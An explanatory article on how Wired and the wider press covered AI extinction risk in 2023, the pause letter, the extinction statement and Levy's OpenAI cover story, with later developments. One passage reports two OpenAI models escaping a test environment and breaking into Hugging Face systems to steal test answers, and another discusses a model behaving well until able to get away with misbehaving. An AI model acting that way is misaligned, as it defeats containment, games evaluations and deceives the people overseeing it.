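# Wired on AI risk in 2023: the OpenAI cover story, the extinction warnings and the board crisis

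## Wired and the press on AI before the warnings

In 2023 the idea that artificial intelligence might end humanity moved from specialist debate into ordinary news. Wired, an American monthly about technology and its effects on culture, business and politics, was among the publications that followed the change. The two Wired journalists who matter most to this story are Steven Levy, the magazine's editor at large, and Will Knight, a senior writer who covers AI. Wired's own pages were not available, so this account relies on interviews with its writers, commentary in other outlets and academic studies of its coverage.

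Four events give the year its shape:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (the pause letter).
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence warning about extinction (the extinction statement).
- September 2023: Levy's "What OpenAI Really Wants" appears online, ahead of Wired's October issue (the cover story).
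- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board fires the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns days later (the board crisis).

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, but its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, note that some writers stretch the term to include consciousness or intelligence far beyond that of humans. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are those that existing AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and surveillance. Much of the 2023 debate was about whether talk of existential risk drew attention away from present harms.

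That is partly a disagreement about framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject to emphasize in a news story. A report on a new chatbot can lead with the hours it saves, the jobs it threatens or its maker's fear of what comes next, and all three versions can be factually correct.

### Wired's record up to 2023

Wired's press office puts its web audience at more than 30 million people a month, according to *Exploring the Relationship between the Coverage of AI in WIRED Magazine* (2024), a study from the Universitat Politècnica de València. The Tow Center's *Optimism or Boosterism* recalls the magazine's early reputation for cheerleading. It cites the communications professor Fred Turner, who says that Kevin Kelly, one of the first editors, thought his job was to stir up conversations and print them.

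That reputation was out of date by the time ChatGPT arrived. In *If you still don't understand why Wired covers politics*, Karpf describes an intermediate period of confrontational reporting on Silicon Valley, followed by Gideon Lichfield's editorship from 2021 to 2023. He considers Lichfield's tenure a bit of a muddle because it produced "critical-but-serious coverage" of a technology bubble. Echauri (2024), in *Tech trends*, reached a similar verdict after studying the Wired website's coverage of generative AI, the metaverse and NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership) between 2021 and 2023. Echauri found that Wired took part in the hype around all three, but that its treatment was moderate and varied and had moved away from the technological determinism scholars used to find there.

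The main source of numbers from before ChatGPT is a 2022 study by Nguyen and Hekman, which Ryazanov and colleagues compare with their own work. Nguyen and Hekman gathered 3,098 articles on AI from January 2010 to May 2021: 1,249 from the Guardian, 701 from Gizmodo, 694 from Wired and 454 from the New York Times. To derive the frames from the articles themselves, they used software to sort the texts by vocabulary. The software kept only nouns, verbs and adjectives that occurred in at least five articles and in no more than 40% of them. It gave each word a weight that rises with its frequency in an article and falls with its frequency across the collection. A clustering algorithm then grouped articles with similar weights.

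The analysis produced fourteen clusters, and the researchers named each one from its ten most characteristic words. For example, the cluster headed by "car", "driving", "autonomous" and "vehicle" became Autonomous Vehicles & Robots. The largest cluster was Robots in Culture, with 691 articles, followed by AI & Research with 564. AI & Governance grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Ryazanov and colleagues object that frames of this kind are topics, and they have a point, because knowing that an article is about health care does not show which side of the subject it stressed.

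Nguyen and Hekman used a different method to study coverage of risk. They closely read 180 articles to compile key phrases for four "data risks", then searched the whole collection for those phrases. Data bias appeared in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cyber-crime and cyber-war in 621, and "information disorder" (such as fake news and deepfakes) in 279. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of the four. Mentions grew more common over the decade and were concentrated in articles about areas where AI was already in use. Nearly 70% of the governance articles mentioned data bias, compared with 11% of those on the development of the technology.

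The study's only figure for Wired alone is an average tone score of 0.08, on a scale where higher means more positive. Gizmodo scored higher, at 0.32, while the Guardian (−0.02) and the New York Times (−0.15) scored lower. These differences deserve little weight, because the gap between Wired and the New York Times is less than a third of the typical spread among articles within either outlet, and a few prolific reporters wrote a large share of the coverage. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote close to 200 of the articles, some for Wired and some for the New York Times.

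Extinction was not among the four risks. An article warning that AI might kill everyone would have been counted as free of risk unless it also used a phrase about bias, surveillance, hacking or false information. Some of these articles are probably in Robots in Culture, whose top words include "fiction", but the published figures do not show how many. The study therefore cannot show how prominent extinction was before 2021, in Wired or anywhere else, and it is not evidence that journalists ignored the subject.

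The press was already covering AI as an existential risk before the 2023 warnings. A blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for English-language items on the subject and found more than 2,000 since 2005, with a marked rise from about 2017. The search ran into 2023, so the total includes some of that year's wave, and because AI news as a whole was growing, the count doesn't show whether the theme took up a larger share of it. *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023) cites earlier work by Brennen, who examined 760 British articles and complained in 2018 that the press was dwelling on threats to the world's existence at the expense of more urgent dangers.

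For the Valencia study, researchers used two standard word lists to score 4,265 articles that Wired had tagged "artificial intelligence" between January 2018 and April 2023, just before the warnings. AFINN adds up a value for each word from −5 to +5 and ignores context, while VADER also adjusts for punctuation, capital letters and modifying words. Both rated most of the articles positive. They also showed the monthly averages for positive and negative language growing over the five years, which the researchers read as polarisation.

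Article length could explain that last result. The scores are sums over all the words in an article, so longer articles would raise both the positive and negative totals even if nobody's opinions changed. (Nguyen and Hekman found that AI articles in their four outlets grew by 39% between 2010 and 2020.) The sample is also loose, since a quarter of the articles never use "AI" or "artificial intelligence", although most of those contain a narrower term such as "machine learning". The finding that the tone was broadly positive is safer because it agrees with research on other outlets. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors' review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

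### Levy and the "AI Dilemma"

In March 2023 Wired published Levy's column "How to Start an AI Panic", about "The AI Dilemma", a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, was best known for campaigning against social media and for the documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

More than a hundred people from media, government, philanthropy and business came to hear Harris and Raskin speak in New York, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023). The two opened by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Later they showed a line in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari said, in effect, that AI is to everything else what nuclear weapons are to the physical world.

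The Daily Beast calls Levy's column "scathing" and reports that he attacked the speakers' populist and sensational rhetoric. He likened it to the tone of *The Social Dilemma*, which had reminded him of *Reefer Madness*, the 1930s scare film about marijuana. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology panics, makes Levy sound milder. In that account, he argues that companies should be thoughtful about rolling out AI, and that thinking clearly is hard when someone presents the technology as the apocalypse. On that reading, Levy accepted that AI called for care but objected to how the warning was made.

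Both articles are polemics against Harris, and citing a respected technology journalist helped their case, so they may make the column sound harsher than it was. The Daily Beast is also careless with details. It calls Levy Wired's editor in chief, which was Lichfield's job, and it places the talk a month after the pause letter while dating Levy's column about the talk to March. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* dates the talk to 9 March, so Levy was probably reacting to the Center alone, before the open letters had made extinction a headline subject.

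The best-documented criticism of Harris concerns the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. The journalist Kara Swisher asked him about it after the presentation, pointing out that it came from a single question in a survey without peer review, with around 150 answers. Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast adds that only 3% of the 4,271 experts contacted by the survey's organisers had answered that question. People already worried about extinction may well be more willing to answer, so the true figure among researchers could be a good deal lower. Weeks later Harris, Raskin and Harari nevertheless built a New York Times essay around the same survey, asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

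The Center's own case is about incentives and does not depend on the survey. Its page says that people inside the AI industry came to it with their concerns in the spring of 2023, and that it recognised a pattern from its years of work on social media, in which capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to steer them, companies were under pressure to beat one another, and their business models exploited human weaknesses. Someone could accept all of this while thinking extinction very unlikely. The Center also defends the talk by citing its results, which it gives as 3.6 million views, briefings for state governors, and encouragement to safety teams inside companies. The influence on governors and safety teams is the Center's own claim, made on a page that asks for donations.

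Levy and the Center disagree mainly about how alarm affects an audience. The Center prides itself on describing risks in ways that "move people from paralysis to action". Levy thought apocalyptic presentation got in the way of thinking. Neither offered evidence about how audiences responded.

Weiss-Blatt goes much further than Levy. In Techdirt she argues that fear had become a sales technique. Altman had described the bad case for AI as "lights out for all of us", and she argues that he was advertising OpenAI's power each time he sounded frightened of it. Bareis (2026) makes a related argument in *Ask Me Anything*, based on a study of company websites, statements by prominent technologists and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, and identifies talk of apocalypse as one of four building blocks of the hype around chatbots. That may be right about the effect, and even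 about some people's motives, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

### The wider press after ChatGPT

Levy was writing just as AI news multiplied. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, but the Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage picked up only in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots. Several research teams have since measured how press coverage changed, but none can be shown to have included Wired, so their results describe the wider press and offer little evidence about Levy's magazine.

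Ryazanov and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. They excluded subscription sites, and they name Wired as an example of the specialised outlets missing from their sample. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. They also used software to label the type of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or a risky situation. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the warning label became three times as common relative to the rest.

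Two annotators then read 400 of the danger-related sentences. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the launch and about two thirds afterwards. Fraud and other specific abuses accounted for much of the increase, but vague threats also doubled, to nearly 30% of the sentences. AGI appeared in about 1.9% of articles both before and after the launch, though the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100.

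The second half of that sample runs to 31 May 2023, so it includes two months of reaction to the pause letter and the first day of the extinction statement. The figures therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of a popular chatbot from the effect of the warnings.

Roe and Perkins collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between January and May 2023. There were 38 in January, 133 in February, 127 in March, 178 in April and 195 in May. The largest increase, from January to February, came before the pause letter. Roe and Perkins classed 37% of the headlines as "impending danger", against 13% for AI's positive capabilities. The danger category is broad, covering both Elon Musk on "annihilation" and a Daily Mail headline about a quarter of jobs being at risk.

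João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch daily De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that comparisons with nuclear weapons were common in all three, as they were in Harris's talk. But the coverage was more than panic, and its recurring message was that AI's impact is unavoidable while its course remains open. Magalhães thinks this message served the big technology companies because it left little room for people who wanted to resist AI outright.

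*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the widest sample. It used a language model to extract the negative effects of AI from news in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It is unclear whether Wired was among the outlets. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 50.6% dealt with societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% with legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, about a seventh of the share for societal risks, even though the period included all of 2023.

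## The pause letter and the extinction statement

### What the two texts asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter, is dated 22 March, thirteen days after Harris and Raskin's talk. It calls for a public and verifiable six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with all the key companies taking part. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts should write shared safety rules, and outsiders should check that everyone follows them. Other AI research could continue.

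The letter also contains proposals for governments, which news reports mostly covered less than the pause. The proposals include new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to identify synthetic media, audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

An obvious difficulty was that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's staff answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover runs above some threshold. They conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, but they mainly hoped that competing companies would use the time to coordinate.

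The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. Other signers, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari, first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The text leaked before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

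The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. It states in a single sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no demand, deadline or remedy. The Center wrote in the preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make widely known how many experts shared that concern.

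More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement on the day it was published, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists as signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Turing Award winners Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. This time the organisers confirmed each name by email or in person.

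The Center kept the statement short deliberately. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The Columbia Journalism Review adds that the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Sam Altman and the other chief executives could therefore endorse the statement without changing anything their companies did, whereas complying with the pause letter would have stopped their next training runs. Critics could pick apart the letter's proposal, but they could dispute only the statement's premise or its signers' motives.

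### Why people signed the letter

Signing the letter turned out to be poor evidence that someone feared extinction. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working on a course project, asked early signers about their reasons. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them in interviews.

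Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not agree with the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but expected the leading signatories to have some public impact.

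They wanted attention, though from different people. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia who works on neuroethics, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach governments because he thought regulators, rather than a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Vardi thought it mattered that technology leaders had publicly called AI too important to leave to the free market.

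They worried mostly about present or near-term harms, including convincing falsehoods, people growing attached to chatbots, fraud with cloned voices, and lost jobs. Winfield was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators, and he called releasing systems that their makers do not understand "just bad engineering". James Koppel, who trains programmers, was one of the few who worried most about existential risk. He argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build anything more powerful than GPT-4.

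About three quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed nothing, and the recruitment favoured MIT. The paper had no peer review. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism of the letter, so some signers may have played down how much they had agreed with it. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was small and biased. Their total of over 50,000 signatures is less reliable. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* gives more than 30,000 at the end of May, which fits the institute's own count. The study can't show what share of all signers feared extinction, but it does establish that some prominent experts signed a text they largely disagreed with, so the signature count is a bad measure of belief.

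### The researchers who objected

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people whose work the institute had cited. Reuters quoted four of them in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter treated questionable ideas as given and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

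The paper's listed authors said in a joint statement that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" (*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded). They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes another part of the statement, in which they accept some of the letter's recommendations but complain that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

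Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that a citation means only that the cited researchers support the sentence that cites them. This defence is weak because the sentence concerns AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", and that phrase was one of the four authors' objections.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different complaint. Her research argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. If she is right, existential risk and present harms are much harder to separate than either camp usually suggested, because a biased or misleading system could contribute to a catastrophe without escaping human control.

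### Headlines about extinction

The extinction statement also had a reluctant signer, the security expert Bruce Schneier. Two days after its publication, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, a risk to take seriously without panicking. The headlines surprised him, including the New York Times's "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" and a similar one from the BBC.

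Those headlines were fair to the statement, since "extinction" is its fifth word. Schneier admitted he should have paid more attention to that word and added, "I should also learn not to sign on to group statements." His case doesn't show that many other signatories misread the statement. But a reporter who wrote that hundreds of experts feared extinction would have been wrong about at least one of them, and could not have discovered the error from a one-sentence text.

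Other critics suspected the signers of ulterior motives. The Columbia Journalism Review reported the charge that industry leaders were hyping the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible, while pushing ahead with a technology that was already causing harm. Bender compared them to a Scooby-Doo villain who uses a monster to distract everyone, and accused them of hiding problems including data theft and energy use. In June the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI posed risks today, an appeal that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

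John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was less suspicious. He told the Review that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously and start managing them. His interviewer had pointed out that Manhattan Project veterans founded the Bulletin, so there was a respectable precedent for people warning about what they had helped to build.

Hendrycks answered that societies can deal with several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent, and said it would be as reckless to ignore present harms as to attend only to them. The Future of Life Institute defended its letter in much the same way, pointing to its support for the EU's AI Act. In October 2023, it joined the youth group Encode Justice in another letter, about both present and future harms.

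That reply addresses whether the two concerns are compatible in principle, but the critics' claim was about what happens in practice, where attention and money are limited. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps and finds gaps between them. For example, talk of extinction may have coincided with a rush of investment in AI, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. The paper also finds that companies' communications show plenty of concern about immediate harms, at least those that could damage their brands. It accepts that extinction talk could distract people if the talk is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not yet exist and explicitly plays down current harms. The Center's press release mentions current harms, so it is a poor example of playing them down.

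### Will Knight's view

In *Tales from the Hype Beat*, a Carnegie Council podcast interview from 26 October 2023, Wired's Will Knight said the field of AI ethics had been "completely flipped upside down" within a year. People who had worked on bias and misinformation were, he said, "suddenly being pushed aside" by people talking about long-term risks. As an example, he cited the international summit that the British government was about to hold, where he expected much of the focus to be on existential risk. He thought issues on which governments could hold companies to account might suffer. These were Knight's own opinions, given to another organisation, and they do not establish Wired's editorial line.

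Knight was particularly interested in the neglected danger that models could be trained to persuade. ChatGPT had learned from people's ratings to give answers that seemed good, and he saw no reason why the same process couldn't produce a model good at selling a product or a political position. He wanted closer study of this and research on whether models deceive people. He found much of the discussion of existential risk "a bit performative" but did not dismiss the subject, and said nobody could disprove the more extreme fears.

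The companies' secrecy bothered him more. They described their technology as potentially the most powerful in history but refused to let outsiders examine it. "That does not feel like science," he said. He was also uneasy that the same companies were driving the discussion of regulation, much of which he called theater, and he doubted that the US government had much interest in restraining an industry it wanted to grow.

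Knight's scepticism about AGI drew on more than a decade of reporting. After each advance, from the chess computer Deep Blue onward, people had mistaken a narrow ability for a general one. He had a "hunch" that machines needed a lot more to reach human-level intelligence, and he noted that even OpenAI was suggesting there might be little more to gain from just adding data and computing power. But he said that he did not know, and that the previous year's progress had astonished people in the field.

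Some of his work for the magazine was much more neutral. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI experts read one of four passages. Three were warnings, and the baseline was a Wired article by Knight, "A New Trick Could Block the Malicious Use of AI", which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. This is only one article, so it is weak evidence about the rest of his work.

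### How the forecast and the worry have held up

Knight's hunch now looks too cautious. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 showing that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its own codebase. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had used an unknown vulnerability to get out of an internal test environment and onto the open internet. They then broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote the same month that leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

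Hinton's forecast has held up better. In 2023 he told NPR that AI might outperform its creators in perhaps five years, after long thinking it was 30 to 50 years away. Knight's narrower point about scaling is harder to settle, because none of these developments lets us separate the effect of more data and computing power from that of new training methods.

Knight was also partly wrong about regulation. By July 2026 the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Nolan describes these restrictions as having few rules and little transparency, so Knight's doubts about *meaningful* regulation have held up better than his view that Washington would not want to interfere.

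*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the worry about displaced attention directly on members of the public. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats from AI. Others read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various outcomes on measures that included how capable AI was of causing them and how serious they would be.

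The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The closest result to a distraction effect was in the second experiment, where the expected impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. It did not fall in the larger third experiment, where participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

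This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who hears about extinction stops caring about bias. But Knight was mainly worried about governments and the ethics field, and five headlines in a survey can't reproduce a year of lobbying or the agenda of a summit. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. So the complaint remains plausible for institutions, but it is mostly untested.

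### What became of the demand to slow down

The six months passed without a pause. The Future of Life Institute went further in its September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter.

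A more cautious version of the pause proposal gained support inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing development.

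The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also signed the extinction statement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Zhao signed from Meta, whose leaders had not signed in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which had 1,324 signers a few days later, according to Willison (2026). The signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a tally reproduced by the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The tally used employee numbers from LinkedIn.

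ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, had a slowdown in its headline, although nobody was asking for an immediate one. The headline went further than the text, whereas the headlines that surprised Schneier had matched the sentence he signed.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, thought the employees had been too soft. He complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the replacement of humanity. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign. The Center for AI Safety had made a similar compromise in 2023, when it left remedies out of its extinction statement.

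Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training and that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By mid-September several AI chief executives were calling for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, while China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

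It is unclear whether the 2023 warnings caused any of this, or added to public fear of AI generally. The Center for AI Safety presented its statement as affirming "growing public sentiment" and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. That poll came before the statement, so it cannot measure the statement's effect, and a single poll can't show growth. Later polls can't separate out the warnings' effect either, because people were also using chatbots and hearing about AI at work in the same years. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi do isolate an effect of headlines, but it was small and was measured in the same survey in which people read them.

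## Steven Levy's cover story on OpenAI

Levy's "What OpenAI Really Wants" went online a little over three months after Altman signed the extinction statement, and the printed issue went on sale on 19 September 2023. Levy discussed the story with C_NCENTRATE, a subscription newsletter. His interviewer said Levy had known Altman for some time and had recently spent a lot of time with him and the OpenAI team in San Francisco.

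Levy took a fairly warm view of Altman. He described Altman as someone who had settled early on a vision of how technology could improve the future, and who would sit through things that bored him for the sake of the mission.

Altman had toured the world that year, meeting national leaders and software developers. The interviewer suspected that the tour was mostly for show, since no government seemed to know what AI companies should be allowed to do. Levy thought this uncertainty made the tour worth Altman's time, because undecided governments are the ones worth talking to. The tour also confirmed OpenAI's place at the centre of the AI boom and introduced Altman to hundreds of developers who might build on its models. Press coverage was largely positive, and the leaders were respectful.

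These are all benefits to OpenAI, which the interviewer had asked about. They also fit Will Knight's complaint that the companies were steering the discussion of their own regulation.

### A gamble on everyone's behalf

The interviewer quoted an aside from Levy's story, that OpenAI's researchers seemed more excited about building AGI than about making it safe, and asked whether such a company could ever be ethical. Levy said the researchers were thinking about consequences and putting a lot of effort into safety, which they believed they could achieve. But he found it paradoxical that some people at OpenAI and other AI companies thought there was a real chance that AGI "wipes us out", yet had "decided unilaterally that it's worth the risk".

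"Unilaterally" is the important word because, even if those researchers have judged the odds correctly, they are risking the lives of billions of people who have had no say.

Altman had already faced a version of this question on ABC. According to The New Atlantis, he argued in the interview that stopping AI could mean giving up cures for diseases and a very good education for every child. The interviewer then asked whether he would push a button to stop it if there were a five percent chance of the world ending. "I would push a button to slow it down," he said. His answer is coherent, because a slowdown would only delay the cures. But the pause letter asked for roughly the same thing, and OpenAI did not pause.

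OpenAI's 2018 charter explains why the company thought it had to build AGI. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would consider that mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that outcome. The company argues that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it must be at the cutting edge itself. But any laboratory could reason this way, and several doing so would produce the race that the charter warns about.

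OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so a lot depends on whether OpenAI is willing to conclude that a rival is both ahead and trustworthy.

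It also depends on recognising AGI when it is near. Levy pressed Altman on this and put the answers in the story, describing them to C_NCENTRATE as "vague by his own admission". OpenAI's official definitions don't settle the question either. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an OpenAI essay from February 2023, defines it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". A model that could out-reason most experts but couldn't run a long project without supervision would arguably meet the second definition but not the first.

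The 2023 essay also describes the company's structure, which was meant to keep money from deciding such questions. A cap on shareholders' returns reduced the incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. A nonprofit governed the company and could override its commercial interests, even cancelling its obligations to shareholders if safety required it. The nonprofit's board used its power over the company two months after Levy's story came out. The structure gave the public no vote. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever argued that the limits and goals of very powerful systems should be set democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, but no democratic process for doing so existed, and OpenAI continued developing its systems.

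The C_NCENTRATE interviewer asked Levy whether anyone could challenge OpenAI without using force. Levy said people had argued for decades about technologies that might have horrible consequences, and ChatGPT had brought that argument into the mainstream. He said everyone now had to decide whether the risks justified "drastic attempts to bottle up AI technology" or whether regulation could balance constraint and innovation. He sounded more sympathetic to regulation, consistent with his March column against apocalyptic presentation, but he left the choice open.

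### Test, release, learn, correct

OpenAI's answer to the danger was to release its models gradually. Levy traced the practice to GPT-2, the 2019 model with which the company first recognised that simply putting its work into the world might be unwise. Combining his description with the 2023 essay gives the following procedure:

1. Test each model before release, including by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave.
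2. Release it while the stakes are still fairly low, so that the public, governments and the economy have time to adjust.
3. Learn from what goes wrong. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very difficult to plan without real use.
4. Correct the weaknesses, and apply the lessons to the next and more powerful model.

The essay says the aim is to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restates the case sympathetically: if change is gradual and people have concrete systems to think about, they can prepare better for both the technical problem of controlling AI and political problems such as unemployment.

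This is a good argument about mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but it fails if a single mistake is permanent. If a system escapes human control for good, or helps someone cause a catastrophe, nobody can apply the lesson to the next version. Levy himself said that there were "no guarantees".

How much gradual release helps therefore depends on whether weak models fail in the same ways as strong ones. If dangerous behaviour appears gradually, developers should learn a lot from years of practice with weaker systems. But a model might behave well only until it is capable enough to get away with behaving badly, in which case the good behaviour of earlier models would be little evidence of its safety. OpenAI later accepted part of this objection in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for future systems.

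In the 2023 essay, OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks were existential, and would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the downsides of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. It did not say how anyone would know when that had happened.

GPT-2 shows how hard that is to judge, even in hindsight. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now calls this "outsized caution" and blames its old belief that AGI would arrive as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees, saying the staged release of GPT-2 already followed the gradual approach. Brundage's objection matters because a precaution against an unlikely disaster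 will usually look unnecessary afterwards, even if it was sensible at the time.

### What Levy's access gave him

Levy has built much of his career on getting companies to cooperate. In the Modern CTO podcast episode *The Beginning Of Tech Giants with Steven Levy*, recorded before the OpenAI story, he said he spent about a year arranging "deep cooperation" from Facebook for a book and then interviewed Mark Zuckerberg nine times. He talked to hundreds of people for his book on Google. Some of his subjects became friends, including members of the original Macintosh team and a Google vice president.

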